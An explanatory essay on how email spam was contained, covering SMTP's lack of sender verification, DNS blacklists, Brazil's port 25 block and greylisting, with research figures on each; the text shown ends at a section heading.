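# How email spam was contained by sender reputation and authentication, and what that implies for content filters in AI safety

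## How email is delivered and what it means that spam was contained

Email spam is unsolicited bulk mail, including advertisements, scams, malicious attachments, and phishing messages, which imitate a bank or an employer to steal passwords. It is nearly as old as networked mail. In May 1978 Gary Thuerk, a marketing manager at the computer maker DEC, advertised a new machine to about 320 users of ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. A colleague typed in the addresses one at a time from a printed directory, according to *We Beat Spam — and Now Your Own Mail Server Can’t Send Anything*, a history on a personal blog. Thirty years later, about nine in ten emails were spam.

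Spam still makes up about half of all email, but little of it reaches inboxes at the large providers. Some people credit controls on who can send mail, and others credit programs that learned to recognise spam. Which explanation is right matters outside email too, because companies that run AI models have to decide how much to rely on judging what a user writes and how much on judging who the user is.

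### One message, from connection to inbox

Email travels by the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP), a set of rules for passing a message from one computer to another. The protocol dates from around 1980, and this account follows the specification *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol* (Klensin, 2008). Suppose a spammer wants to advertise pills to Alice, whose address is alice@example.org.

The spammer's machine looks up example.org in the domain name system, the internet's directory of names, to find the server that accepts Alice's mail, and opens a connection to it. Alice's server sees the IP address, the number that identifies the machine at the other end, and the sender cannot easily fake it. In SMTP, the sending machine must wait for the server's reply to each command before it continues. The replies go to the IP address that the server sees, so a spammer who supplied a false one would never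 receive them and the exchange would stall. But the spammer can send through somebody else's machine, because SMTP allows servers to relay mail for one another. *We Beat Spam* reports that in the mid-1990s more than 90% of servers would relay mail for any stranger. Alice's server then saw the relay's address, not the spammer's.

Next the sending machine greets the server and gives its own name. It can give any name it likes.

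After the greeting, the sender transmits the envelope, which consists of two commands. The first gives the address the message comes from, where any failure notice will go, and the second gives the recipient's address. The sender can invent the "from" address, because SMTP does not check it against the IP address or confirm it with its owner, but the recipient's address must be real for the message to reach Alice. The same exchange can name many recipients at example.org, and Klensin encourages senders to transmit a single copy of the message for all of them, which is efficient but also helps spammers.

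The message itself is sent next, starting with its headers, the lines marked From, To, Subject and Date. The spammer's software writes these lines, and SMTP does not require the From line to match the envelope address. Alice's mail program shows her the From line, so she may see the name of her bank while the envelope carries a different address. Each server that handles the message also adds a line recording where it got it. Alice's provider can trust the line its own server wrote, but the older lines below it may be forged.

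The body follows, with any text, pictures, links and attachments. The spammer chooses all of it, but a message meant to sell something needs a link or phone number that works.

Finally, the server accepts or refuses the message. Klensin requires a server that has accepted a message either to deliver it or to report the failure, and if the sender's address in the envelope is forged, the report goes to whoever owns that address. This gives receivers a reason to refuse suspicious mail early, when they may have little more than an IP address to go on. SMTP does not specify where accepted mail is filed, so Alice's provider decides whether the pill advertisement goes to her inbox or her spam folder.

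SMTP does not verify the sender at any step. American River College's course page *4.4 Spoofing/Authentication* explains that a recipient who gets a message that appears to come from a friend can do little, with SMTP alone, to find out whether it did. Later standards added a check outside SMTP, but they took a long time to spread. As late as October 2023, Kumaran (2023), then the Gmail product manager responsible for security, wrote in *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* that it was "still sometimes impossible to verify who an email is from".

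### Why bulk mail pays, and how a filter reads it

*You've Got (Junk) Email* observed that sending email to millions of people is almost as easy as sending it to one. This is why spam can be profitable. A mailing breaks even when the number of inboxes it reaches, times the fraction of recipients who buy, times the profit per sale, equals the cost of sending. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million messages cost $100 to send and each sale earns $50. The spammer then needs two buyers to break even. If every message arrives, that is a response rate of two in a million. If a filter stops 99.9% of them, only a thousand arrive and the required rate rises to two in a thousand, which is much harder to get from people who didn't ask for the email. Defenders can therefore make spam less profitable by letting fewer messages through or by raising the cost of sending them.

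A content classifier reduces the number of spam messages that get through by judging each message on what it says, regardless of who sent it. Some classifiers are lists of forbidden phrases, and others are statistical models that have learned from large collections of sorted mail which words tend to occur in spam. Spammers choose the words, so they can change them to avoid detection. A rule that blocks "viagra" misses "via gra", which recipients can still read. If the operator widens the rule to ignore spaces, it starts to block legitimate mail. *Modern anti-spam and E2E crypto* (Hearn, 2014) recalls that a text-matching rule at Gmail once blocked mail from an Italian woman called Olivia Gradina, because the end of her first name and the start of her last name spell "viagra". Learned models resist this sort of trick better than phrase lists do, and much of the disagreement about content classifiers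 is over how much better.

### Three measures of containment

"Spam was contained" can mean that spammers send less of it, that it makes up less of the world's mail, or that less of it reaches readers. One of these can rise while another falls. *Are Spammers Giving Up?* (sfjoe, 2007), a Slashdot post from November 2007, quoted a Wired article in which experts said that spam attempts were still rising while the amount reaching most users' inboxes had stayed about flat.

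Security companies estimate the world's spam volume by extrapolating from their own customers' mail. In a comment under Cisco's *Spam Hits Three Year High Water Mark*, a former leader of the project behind the company's world volume graph called the graph an estimate because Cisco does not see all the world's traffic. Estimates vary widely. For the 2010 peak, The Week's *The 'dramatic' drop in spam email* gave 200 billion messages a day, while Simpson's *Spam Volume Drops Over The Holidays, And Then Restarts* gave 300 to 350 billion.

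Many of the spam totals now in circulation come from multiplying an estimate of all email by spam's share of it. Red Search, a marketing site, multiplied a projection of nearly 362 billion emails a day for 2024 by a share of "over 40%" to get 145 billion spam messages a day. It described these messages as entering users' inboxes, which ignores filtering. The same method with the 2025 share given below yields about 163 billion. These figures are useful for little more than the order of magnitude. The nearest thing to a current count covers only Gmail. Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe*, an undated product page, puts the spam that Gmail blocks at nearly 10 million messages a minute, or roughly 14 billion a day.

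Spam's share of email traffic is better established, though these numbers also come from security vendors. Kaspersky's *Spam and phishing in 2025* (2026) put it at 44.99% of global email for the year, down 2.28 percentage points from 2024. The share rose to 52.87% in November and 51.80% in December, from about 43.5% for most of the preceding months. Kaspersky counts scams, phishing and malware as spam, along with advertising. Barracuda's *How AI and phishing-as-a-service are changing the email threat landscape* (2026) reports that one in three of the more than 3.1 billion emails the company analysed in January 2026 was malicious or unwanted. The two figures may differ because the companies have different customers, used different definitions or covered different periods, and neither company has a random sample of the world's mail.

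Spam's share of email also understates how much has changed. At a 90% share, there are 900 spam messages for every hundred others, and at 45% there are about 82. The share has halved, but the ratio of spam to other mail has fallen by a factor of eleven. Some of that fall could come from growth in wanted mail, even if no spammer gave up.

The commonly quoted figure for spam that reaches inboxes is Google's. The current version, on the same undated page, is that Gmail "blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing attempts, and malware from reaching you". Kumaran gave the same percentage in 2023. This is a company's claim about its own product, and outsiders cannot check it because only Google sees both what Gmail stopped and what it let through. Google also has trouble checking it, because its count of missed spam must depend in part on users' reports, and its own engineers have written that many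 users rarely or never press the report button.

The wording of the claim has also changed. In 2015, Google said that less than 0.1% of the mail in the average Gmail inbox was spam, according to Van Allen (2015), *Gmail Spam Filter Getting Smarter, Now Blocks 99.9% of Spam*. The headline instead gives the share of spam blocked, which is a different quantity. If Alice gets a thousand wanted messages and a thousand spam messages, and one spam message gets through, Gmail has blocked 99.9% of the spam and spam makes up about 0.1% of her inbox, so the two statements agree. If she gets nine thousand spam messages, the same filter lets nine through, and spam makes up about 0.9% of her inbox. ITPro's *Google claims to block 99.9% of phishing attacks using machine learning* reports "over 99.9% accuracy", a measure that would normally include wanted mail wrongly blocked, which the other two figures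 leave out.

If the claim is accurate and the 14 billion messages blocked each day are 99.9% of all spam, about 14 million still get through. Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday* mentions "billions of inboxes", so that is less than one a day for every hundred accounts. Most people would call that contained, even if the true rate were several times higher.

### Two explanations

The explanation to be tested here is that controls on sender identity were the main reason spam was contained. A sender identity is anything that marks the source of a message and that a receiver can remember, such as an IP address, a domain or an account. The controls include blacklists, reputation and authentication. Blacklists are shared lists of IP addresses or domains whose mail receivers refuse or mark down. Reputation is a score that sums up how receivers judged a source's past mail. Authentication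 is a check that the domain a message claims to come from authorized it. The controls can also include the checks that providers run on people who open accounts, and takedowns of botnets, the networks of infected computers through which spammers send.

Hearn spent about four and a half years on Gmail's abuse team. In a message to a cryptography mailing list, *Google End-to-End plans on using key directories with a CT-like verification protocol*, Hearn (2014) wrote that the reputation of the originating IP address and of the domains in a message's links together get a filter to "perhaps 90%+ coverage immediately", and that raw text analysis contributes comparatively little. His reason was that spammers need a steady supply of IP addresses and domains, which cost money, whereas rewording a message is free. This is good first-hand evidence, but the 90% figure is one engineer's round number,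 from memory, about one provider.

The dates don't fit well with the more popular account, which credits authentication with containing spam. *We Beat Spam* argues that the one thing defenders got right in thirty years was to stop asking whether a message looks like spam and start asking whether it came from the domain it names. But it also says that authentication took real effect only in the 2020s, when Google and Yahoo began to require it, and Hearn thought that Gmail had won its spam war, "for now", by 2014.

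The rival explanation is that machine learning contained spam. *The War Against Spam*, a short 2007 workshop paper by three Google engineers, Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, calls fighting spam "a success story of real-world machine learning". Google has continued to credit machine learning. In December 2024 it said that a new large language model, trained on phishing, malware and spam, by itself blocks 20% more spam than before. That figure is hard to interpret. A filter that already stops 99.9% of spam can block at most about 0.1% more, so the 20% must refer to a narrower class of messages, or the amount of spam arriving must have grown.

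The two explanations overlap. Taylor and colleagues list sender reputation and authentication among the parts of Google's system, and they describe reputation scoring as itself a simple form of machine learning. Both explanations therefore involve programs that learn, and the dispute is over whether they learned mainly about sources or mainly about words. Links are hard to place on either side. A link is in the body of the message, so a program that reads it is reading content, but the spammer had to register or hijack the domain it points to, and a receiver can remember that domain. *Spam-resistance of different systems* (Perrin, 2014), summarising Hearn, counts links as contents, although Hearn called them metadata. A good part of the 90% therefore counts as either content or metadata, depending on how links are classified.

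Identity controls stop most spam, but the filtering that catches the rest still makes a large difference to the recipient. By Hearn's figure, identity controls stop at least 900 of every 1,000 spam messages, and by Google's, Gmail lets only one through. The figures come from different years, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that something else catches up to 99. Without it, Alice could find as many as 100 spam messages in her inbox for every one she finds now. Hearn wrote that Gmail scored many other features of a message and kept most of them secret, and he didn't say how many concerned the wording.

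## Blacklists of sending IP addresses

An IP address that Alice's server has never seen before gives it little information about the sender. But another server may have received spam from that address an hour ago, and a blacklist lets Alice's server use that information. Dave Rand and Paul Vixie, two internet engineers, started the first blacklist in 1997, and mail servers still consult its successors in much the same way.

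### Looking up an address

Blacklists use the domain name system, the same directory the spammer's machine used to find Alice's server. *DNS Blacklists and Whitelists* (Levine, 2010) explains the lookup with an imaginary list named bad.example.com. Suppose the spammer connects from the address 192.0.2.99.

1. Alice's server reverses the order of the four numbers and puts the name of the list after them, which gives 99.2.0.192.bad.example.com. The order changes because a domain name ends with its most general part, while an IP address begins with it.
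2. The server looks this name up as if it belonged to a machine. No such machine exists, but if 192.0.2.99 is on the list, the list's operator has created an entry under that name.
3. If the server finds an entry, it gets back a dummy address, by convention 127.0.0.2, which stands for "listed". If there is no entry, it learns that the name does not exist and carries on with the connection.
4. The entry can also hold a line of text with the reason for the listing. Alice's server refuses the mail and returns this text as the error message, so a legitimate sender can find out which list to complain to.

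Many servers check several lists in turn and refuse the mail at the first match. Others count a match as one item in a score. An operator can merge several lists into one by giving each reason for listing its own number. If 127.0.0.2 stands for an open relay (a server that forwards mail for any stranger) and 127.0.0.4 for a machine infected with malware, an address listed for both reasons gets 127.0.0.6.

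The lookup takes one short query, and the server keeps the answer for a while in case the same address connects again. A server that refuses the mail at this point does not have to receive or analyse the message. Rewording the message does not help the spammer, because the lookup depends only on the address.

### How addresses get onto a list and off it

The operator of a list still needs a way to tell who sends spam. One way is the spam trap, an email address that belongs to nobody. No one has a reason to write to it, so the operator can treat any mail that arrives there as spam without judging its content. Legitimate companies sometimes send mail to traps too, when they buy old mailing lists or a customer mistypes an address. Spamhaus' *About the Data*, a help page from the best-known operator today, therefore advises senders to use "double opt-in", in which new subscribers confirm that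 they want the mail.

Other listings begin with a complaint. At the Mail Abuse Prevention System (MAPS), the organisation that grew around Rand and Vixie's list, a complaint went to an investigator, who first checked that the complainant had followed the rules for evidence. According to Chief Marketer's *So What's MAPS Really All About*, a single complaint was never enough, and some anti-spam campaigners were outraged at how hard it was to get a spammer listed. Operators of relay lists could also test a suspect server by trying to send mail through it. The guidelines in *Overview of Best Email DNS-Based List (DNSBL) Operational Practices* (Lewis and Sergeant, 2012) allow such tests only when there is a specific reason to suspect the server, such as a message it sent to a trap.

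Spamhaus maintains its Spamhaus Block List (SBL) of known spammers by hand. Its Exploits Block List (XBL) automatically collects the addresses of infected machines and others caught sending spam. A third list covers home-user addresses that should not send mail directly.

The SBL and XBL remove addresses differently. An address leaves the SBL only after somebody has confirmed that the problem is over. In *Spam Mitigation using Spatio-Temporal Reputations from Blacklist History*, West, Aviv and colleagues tracked the lists during 2009 and found that 80% of XBL entries disappeared about five days after they appeared. Lewis and Sergeant recommend short expiry times for automated lists, and even removal on request with no questions asked, because a good detector will soon catch an address that resumes spamming. Of the addresses that West and colleagues saw leave the lists, 26% were relisted within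 ten days and 47% within ten weeks.

### From the Realtime Blackhole List to Spamhaus

Rand and Vixie first distributed their Realtime Blackhole List to routers, the machines that direct internet traffic. Networks that used it blocked all traffic from the listed addresses, including web traffic, but many network managers wanted to block only mail. A later version let mail programs check addresses against the list through the domain name system. Levine credits Rand and Vixie with this version, but Vixie (2008), in *History Question*, credits Eric Ziegast, an employee of his, who wrote it on 3 October 1997 while tidying up the company's mail configuration. The rule that made the mail program consult the list was four lines long.

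Lewis and Sergeant write that this first list had a major impact on spammers who sent from fixed addresses, and that spammers then turned to other people's open relays. New lists covered the relays. Al Iverson published one in May 1999, and MAPS later took it over, as he recalls in Spam Resource's *MAPS ancient history* (2008). Ramachandran and Feamster judged in *Understanding the Network-Level Behavior of Spammers* (2006) that blacklists appeared to have "all but extinguished" spam through open relays. The lists probably deserve only part of the credit, because administrators were also closing their relays, although the risk of being listed gave them a good reason to. Spammers moved on to infected home computers.

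MAPS lost its lead. The security company Trend Micro now owns the name RBL in the United States, and West and colleagues subscribed to Spamhaus when they needed a popular provider in 2009. By 2012, Lewis and Sergeant knew of more than 700 public lists.

### How much spam came from listed addresses

To measure what the lists caught, Ramachandran and Feamster registered a domain with no users, so that any mail sent to it was spam. The domain received about 10 million messages between August 2004 and January 2006. Their server looked up each sending address on eight blacklists as the message arrived, because a listing added later would not have helped the receiver block it. About 80% of the spam came from addresses already on at least one list, and more than half came from addresses on two or more.

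Ramachandran and Feamster had expected blacklists to do worse, because most bots, the infected computers in a botnet, were visible only briefly. They had the addresses of about 117,000 machines infected with a worm named Bobax, which researchers had obtained by taking over the domain name that the worm's operator used to send commands. Of these, 4,693 had sent spam to the trap domain. About 65% of them did so only once in eighteen months, and nearly three-quarters were active for less than two minutes. A receiver working alone could learn nothing useful from a bot that never sent it a second message. Yet about 95% of the bots were on at least one blacklist, according to Ramachandran and Feamster's slides on the study. The bots had also sent spam to other people, and someone else had already detected them.

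The lists did much worse against a technique that few spammers had mastered. A spammer would announce to the internet's routers that a huge block of addresses, often unused, could now be reached through his network, send spam from addresses scattered across the block, and then withdraw the announcement, sometimes within minutes. Only half of the addresses that sent this spam were on any list. The technique accounted for at most 10% of the spam, but because of it and the short-lived bots, Ramachandran and Feamster predicted that blacklists would become "much less effective over time".

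That had not happened by 2009, at least at the University of Pennsylvania. West and colleagues analysed about 31 million message headers that reached its engineering school's mail servers between August and December of that year. The Spamhaus lists caught 91.0% of the spam from outside the university and wrongly blocked 0.74% of the wanted mail. Ramachandran and Feamster could not measure wrongly blocked mail, since nobody sent wanted mail to their trap. The two results are not directly comparable because they come from different lists and different mail, and neither is a sample of the whole internet. The Pennsylvania study also relied on Proofpoint, a commercial filter, to identify spam. If Proofpoint itself consulted blacklists, that would have inflated its agreement with the Spamhaus lists.

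Even so, 91% is close to Hearn's "perhaps 90%+" for Gmail, and it comes from IP addresses alone, whereas his figure included the domains in links. But if 900 of every thousand incoming messages are spam, lists this accurate would let through 81 of them along with 99 wanted messages, so almost half of Alice's inbox would still be spam.

### Judging addresses that no list has caught

Spammers' addresses cluster. In Ramachandran and Feamster's data, 85% of the sending addresses sent fewer than ten messages each. But among the blocks of 256 neighbouring addresses that sent any spam, less than 3% sent half of it. A receiver might therefore judge an unknown address by its neighbourhood, and two research systems tried this.

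*Detecting Spammers with SNARE* (Hao, Syed and colleagues, 2009) describes SNARE, a system that scores a sender from thirteen features without reading the words of a message. Five of them are available from the first packet: which network the address belongs to, how close its nearest mail-sending neighbours are, how far it is from the receiver, the time of day, and whether the machine accepts mail connections itself. Distance helps because 90% of clearly legitimate messages travelled about 2,500 miles or less. The other features cover message length, the number of recipients, and averages over the past day.

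Hao and colleagues trained a learning program on three days of logs from McAfee's sender reputation service and tested it on the next day, repeating this ten times over data from autumn 2007. They set the program to catch 70% of spam, which they took to be the rate of the blacklists of the time. At that setting, it mistakenly blocked 0.44% of wanted mail using only the first-packet features and 0.20% using all thirteen features. These tests used only messages that McAfee had rated as certainly spam or certainly wanted, so results on ordinary mail would be worse. For addresses that had not appeared in the training data, it mistakenly blocked 5.2% of wanted mail, far too much for a filter that deletes mail outright. Hao and colleagues proposed using the program as a first stage, followed by slower checks.

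The second system, PreSTA (2010), came from West and colleagues' Pennsylvania study. It used the blacklists' own history. In a simplified notation, it gave each sender a reputation

R = 1 − (1/M) × Σ 2^(−t/10) / n

The sum runs over past XBL listings, t is the number of days since each one ended, n is the number of addresses in the group, and M is the largest value that the sum can normally reach. A listing's weight halves every ten days after it ends. PreSTA computes R for the address alone (n = 1), for the 768 addresses around it, and for the whole network it belongs to. A classifier, retrained every four days, then uses the three values to label the mail as spam or not.

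The paper describes one address that was listed twice, with about two days in between. It sent the university no spam while it was listed and 150 spam messages while it was not, so the spammer was probably watching the lists. PreSTA would still have had the first listing on record. However, about 90% of the spam came from addresses with no past listings, while only 3% came from networks with none, so most of the evidence came from past listings of other addresses in the same network.

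On average, PreSTA caught 25.7% of the spam that the Spamhaus lists had missed, and up to half in its best periods. This raised the total caught from 91.0% to about 93%, but West and colleagues tuned the program to allow errors on about 0.5% of wanted mail. The lists had caught 91% of spam with an error rate only somewhat higher. PreSTA was steadier than the lists, whose catch varied by 18% over the study, but West and colleagues did not claim that it could replace filters that read the message.

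### Delay, shared addresses and IPv6

A list can include an address only after someone has received spam from it. In 2009 the lists that West and colleagues used added some 4,500 addresses, nearly the whole range of a Polish mobile provider, over several days. Each of those addresses could send freely for some time before it was listed. Hao and colleagues cite earlier work in which about 10% of the addresses that sent spam on any given day had never been seen before. The delay also helps spammers who send a little mail from each of many addresses, since each address takes longer to attract notice.

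An IP address also doesn't reliably identify a person. Internet providers reassign addresses among their customers, so a family can be given an address that was listed because of a stranger's infected computer. Short expiry times limit this harm, but they also let the spammer back sooner. At large mail services, thousands or millions of users share the same few addresses. Blocking Gmail's servers would stop some spam and a great deal of wanted mail, which is why most list operators don't list them, as Iverson explains in Spam Resource's *There's No Blocklist Conspiracy*. Some lists include whole ranges because of a few bad addresses. Lewis and Sergeant accept this practice, with its "collateral damage" to innocent senders, as long as the operator discloses it.

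IPv6 makes it much harder to choose between listing single addresses and listing ranges. IPv4 addresses have 32 bits, which allows about 4.3 billion of them, while IPv6 addresses have 128 bits. A single standard IPv6 subnet, which one household or rented server may have to itself, contains 2^64 addresses, about four billion times as many as all of IPv4. A spammer could therefore send every message from a new address and never reuse one that had been blacklisted. An operator can list entire blocks instead, but then has to guess how large a block one customer controls, and a guess that is too large also blocks the customer's neighbours.

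### The dispute over who judges

From the start, people objected that a few private individuals were deciding whose mail got through. In *RBL Update*, Vixie (1998) told other network operators in June 1998 that his list had blocked Microsoft for the second time. During the block, which lasted three and a half days, Microsoft moved its mail relays to different addresses. Vixie supposed it hoped nobody would notice. Companies that sent bulk mail went to court. MAPS had published a page titled "How to Sue Us" that invited spammers to help it create case law, and according to Surf Wiki it faced at least three lawsuits in 2000, including one from the polling company Harris Interactive.

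Operators also had conflicts of interest. Two executives of the network company Abovenet were also owners of MAPS, and Abovenet cut off ORBS, a rival list whose operators scanned the internet for open relays. Vixie maintained that ORBS had broken Abovenet's terms of use, and that the decision would have surprised nobody without the link to MAPS. Other operators listed people who had insulted them, which Lewis and Sergeant allow if the operator says so openly. Some charged a fee for removal. Lewis and Sergeant write that this "steers perilously close to notions of extortion" and tell operators never to do it.

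That tolerance follows from the operators' main defence, which is that a blacklist is a published opinion and blocks nothing by itself. Mail administrators choose to use it, and Lewis and Sergeant hold them responsible for the result. Valdis Kletnieks, a supporter of MAPS whom Vixie quoted in *Stealth Blocking* (2001), likewise argued that the service existed because competent administrators wanted protection from badly run servers. This is a good answer for the hundreds of lists that hardly anyone used, but a weaker one for the popular lists. Neither Alice nor the people who write to her choose the lists her provider consults, and the administrator who does choose may not be paying attention. Lewis and Sergeant report that tens of thousands of sites used the popular lists and that few monitored them well. Some operators who wanted to close down therefore listed the entire internet to force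 administrators to stop querying their lists. Any server that still relied on such a list could reject all its incoming mail.

### Blacklists in 2025 and 2026

Most of the early lists are gone. By early 2025 Iverson had recorded the closure of more than 30 lists and the organisations behind them, most recently NixSPAM and SORBS. Some operators faced legal threats, but more often they decided the work was no longer worth it. He thought a dozen lists at most were still in wide use. The large providers had moved beyond simply refusing mail by IP address. Gmail in particular relied heavily on domain reputation, which let it block a spammer and accept other mail from the same server. IP addresses still mattered for the worst sources, such as botnets.

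Spamhaus is still operating and says it protects 4.5 billion mailboxes, though that figure doesn't show how much of the filtering in those mailboxes depends on its data. Egressif's *Spamhaus Blocklists*, a vendor's guide last checked in June 2026, describes a family of lists that serve different purposes, with free removal from all of them. Intra2net's *Results for zen.spamhaus.org*, a vendor's weekly comparison from March to May 2026, put the overlap between Spamhaus's combined list and the rival SpamCop at about 54%, so the remaining lists do not simply duplicate one another. Spamhaus now also processes 3 million domains a day, alongside 7.5 million IP addresses.

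## Port 25 blocking, greylisting and other checks at delivery

A blacklist can help Alice's server only after somebody has received spam from an address. Several other controls work on machines that nobody has seen before. Much of the world's spam came from infected home computers. These controls either stop those computers from connecting to other people's mail servers or exploit the computers' failure to behave like real mail servers.

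### Why home computers could send mail

A computer on the internet offers each of its services at a numbered port, and mail servers accept mail from one another at port 25. Ordinary home users don't need to connect to Alice's server there, because their mail programs hand each message to their own provider's server, which finds the recipient's server and passes the message on. But for years nothing stopped a home computer from connecting to Alice's server directly. Bots sent their spam this way, so it never went through the provider's mail server and the provider could not filter it.

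The remedy is to separate submitting mail from passing it between servers. Customers submit their mail on port 587 to a relay that requires a username and password, while mail servers still use port 25 among themselves. The access provider blocks any connection from a home line to port 25 on an outside machine. People who read their mail in a web browser notice nothing, because their computers never used port 25.

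After this change, a bot has to send its spam through the relay with the customer's password. The provider can then see how much mail each account sends, filter the mail, and suspend the account. Levine (2013), in slides for an inter-American telecommunications meeting, listed blocking bots and allowing filtering as benefits of managing the port.

### Brazil's port 25 programme

In 2009 Brazil had more IP addresses than any other country on the Composite Blocking List (CBL), which uses large spam traps to find infected and hijacked machines. Most of the spammers, however, were in other countries. CERT.br, the national computer security team, had placed ten decoy computers that looked open to abuse on Brazilian home and business connections. In 466 days the decoys collected about 525 million messages, addressed to 4.8 billion recipients. According to CERT.br (2010), 99.84% of the connections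 to the decoys came from abroad, and the spammers used all the available upload capacity.

Some telecoms operators wanted to block the ports through which spammers got into home computers. Klaus Steding-Jessen, one of the engineers behind the decoys, advised against it. He told Souza and Monteiro (2017, *Fighting Internet spam in Brazil*) that spammers had many ways in but always sent their mail out through port 25.

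The technical change was simple but took about eight years. The Brazilian Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br), a body of government, business, academic and civil society members, began work on it in 2005. The operators could not block port 25 immediately, because customers whose mail programs still used it would have been unable to send mail, and the operators did not know how many such customers there were. The parties therefore agreed that email providers would first move at least 90% of their users to port 587, and that the operators would then block port 25 on home and mobile networks only. The operators also feared consumer complaints, so the Ministry of Justice issued a supporting note saying that a customer with a legitimate need could keep the port open. The operators began the final stage in December 2012, with a deadline of March 2013.

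CGI.br's *Brazil no longer in the list of top 10 countries* (2013) reported the results in April. The number of Brazilian addresses on the CBL had fallen from more than a million in 2009, 17% of the total, to fewer than 110,000, or 2%, and Brazil ranked 18th. By October it ranked 25th, according to Faulhaber and Hoepers (2013) in *Port 25 Management in Brazil*.

The drop is large, but the comparison overstates the programme's effect, because the baseline is three years older than the block and the count changed a great deal in the meantime. CERT.br (2008) had found 619,160 Brazilian addresses on the list in December 2008, so the number rose by more than half within about a year. By May 2010 India had the most addresses, with 1,235,078, which suggests that Brazil had lost first place long before the operators acted. Henrique Faulhaber, who coordinated the programme, said that progress over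 the previous six months had been very good and that the final stage had clearly influenced it. Improvement at the time of the block is better evidence than the comparison with 2009, although this account comes from the people who ran the programme.

The number of listed addresses probably did not fall everywhere as it did in Brazil. The published percentages imply that the whole list held about six million addresses in 2009 and about five and a half million in 2013, so machines in other countries made up most of the difference. The block also did not clean the infected computers. The CBL counts machines that have sent spam in the last ten days, so an infected machine that can't reach anybody's port 25 drops off the list. Faulhaber and Hoepers argued that such a machine is worth less on the black market, which is plausible, but they gave no prices.

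### The Policy Block List

Alice's provider cannot make a foreign access provider block port 25, but it can refuse the mail at its own end. Spamhaus's Policy Block List contains the address ranges of home and other end-user connections, which should never deliver mail directly to outside servers. Access providers supply some of these ranges. Alice's server checks the connecting address against the list as it would with any other blacklist.

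An address can be on this list without ever having sent spam, so the list already covers a home computer that was infected a minute ago. It also blocks mail from people who run their own mail server at home. Spamhaus lets them remove a single address, and otherwise they must send through a relay. A provider must also avoid applying the list to its own customers when they submit mail, since they connect from these same addresses.

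### How greylisting works

Greylisting tests whether an unfamiliar sender will try again. In SMTP, a receiving server can reply with a "temporary failure", for example when its disk is full, and a proper mail server will keep the message and retry later. Many spam programs don't retry. Harris (2003), in *The Next Step in the Spam Control War*, proposed giving this reply to every unfamiliar sender.

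A greylisting server records the IP address of the sending machine, the sender's address in the envelope, and the recipient's address. It does not look at the message. *Greylisting*, a guide for mail administrators, gives Harris's timings. The server refuses a new combination for one hour, forgets it after four hours if no retry has succeeded, and remembers a successful one for at least a month. If Ben writes to Alice for the first time and his server retries every fifteen minutes, his message is delayed by about an hour.

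- **10:00.** Alice's server has no record of this combination. It stores the three items and replies with code 451, a temporary failure.
- **10:15, 10:30 and 10:45.** Ben's server retries, and Alice's server refuses each time because the hour is not up.
- **11:00.** Alice's server accepts the message. For at least the next month, Ben's mail to her from the same server arrives without delay.

A bot that also connects at 10:00 gets the same reply and moves on to the next address on its list. If it tries again at 15:00, the record has expired and the one-hour wait starts again.

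*Email Greylisting* (Kucherawy and Crocker, 2012), the standard on the subject, describes greylisting as a way to treat senders who have no reputation yet. The server gives them worse service until it has a reason to improve it.

### How much spam greylisting stopped

Published figures for how much spam greylisting stops range from about half to 97%, partly because they count different things. Harris claimed over 97% in the announcement preserved in *New proposal for spam blocking* (2003), based on tests on a few small mail hosts with fewer than 100 users. The administrators' guide gives about 90%.

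An independent test within two weeks of the announcement gave a less favorable result. Nelson (2003), in *Some more data points*, set up 100 addresses with no other filtering and counted 1,102 different combinations of machine, sender and recipient over nine days. There were 515 deliveries, but only 203 were "unique", because once a combination has passed greylisting, later messages with the same combination pass too. The 203 unique deliveries suggest that greylisting stopped about 80% of the combinations. Most of the deliveries came near the end, and Nelson wondered whether he had made a mistake or some spammers had already adapted.

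Larger sites reported lower numbers. OpenBSD's *Effectiveness of Greylisting*, slides by an administrator who had installed it at the University of Alberta and elsewhere, reported a 50 to 65% reduction in mail sessions. Sessions include wanted mail, so the share of spam stopped must have been higher. In 2011 Levine found that about half of the machines his server had greylisted over a week never retried, compared with about two-thirds over a year. He attributed the difference to the shutdown during that year of several botnets that evidently didn't retry.

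Harris expected spammers to adapt to greylisting, but thought it would do them little good, because a bot that waits an hour and returns from the same address gives other people an hour to blacklist it. Levine later checked this argument against his logs. In CircleID's *Greylisting Still Works*, he reported that the delay could have given blacklists time to list the sender in at most 5.3% of cases. On his server, at least, greylisting worked because spam programs did not retry.

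### The bots that learned to retry

Pagani, De Astis and colleagues tested greylisting on actual spam programs in *Measuring the Role of Greylisting and Nolisting in Fighting Spam*. They collected eleven samples from the malware families that, according to Symantec, sent 93% of botnet spam and over 70% of all spam in 2014. They ran each sample on an isolated machine and redirected its mail to their own server, which greylisted it for five seconds, five minutes or six hours.

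Greylisting blocked every message from Cutwail and both versions of Darkmailer, which were responsible for about 43% of the world's spam. Kelihos, the second-largest family, got through. It waited at least 300 seconds before trying again, even when the server's delay was shorter, presumably because 300 seconds is the default in popular greylisting software. When the delay was six hours, Kelihos kept trying for about a day and still delivered its spam, so a longer delay would mainly have held up legitimate mail.

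Pagani and colleagues also tested nolisting, a cruder method. A domain can list several mail servers in order of preference, and a proper sender that cannot reach the first must try the next. With nolisting, the first server never answers. Kelihos tried only the first server and failed. Cutwail went straight to the last, and Darkmailer tried them in the proper order, so both got through. Every family was stopped by either greylisting or nolisting, but eleven samples from one year are too few to support a general rule.

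Cutwail still did not retry in 2015, twelve years after Harris published his proposal, probably because retrying wasn't worthwhile. Although the code is not hard to write, a bot that retries must remember every refused message and make second visits when it could be trying new addresses. If few of its targets use greylisting, it reaches more people by moving on. Greylisting may therefore have lasted partly because not everybody used it.

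### Delay to wanted mail

Greylisting delays mail from each new correspondent once. Researchers at HP Labs reported a fairly high rate of delay for legitimate mail, but Harris (2004), in *Technical paper from HP mentions Greylisting*, objected that they had included the first weeks, when every correspondent is new to the server. He thought the rate would be much lower if those weeks were left out and known good servers were exempted.

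The length of the delay depends on when the sender retries, which the receiver doesn't control. At a computer science department in Milan that greylisted mail for five minutes, Pagani and colleagues found that only half of the greylisted messages arrived within ten minutes, and some took more than fifty. They could not tell from the logs which messages were spam, so they sent messages from ten webmail services to a server that greylisted for six hours. Messages from eight services got through, but AOL gave up after about half an hour, and the Chinese service QQ also failed. Five of the ten retried from more than one IP address, and Gmail used seven. Greylisting records the address, so a retry from a new one can look like a new sender. Administrators therefore exempt the large providers, and greylisting no longer tests any spam that comes from them.

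### Checks on the recipient and the protocol

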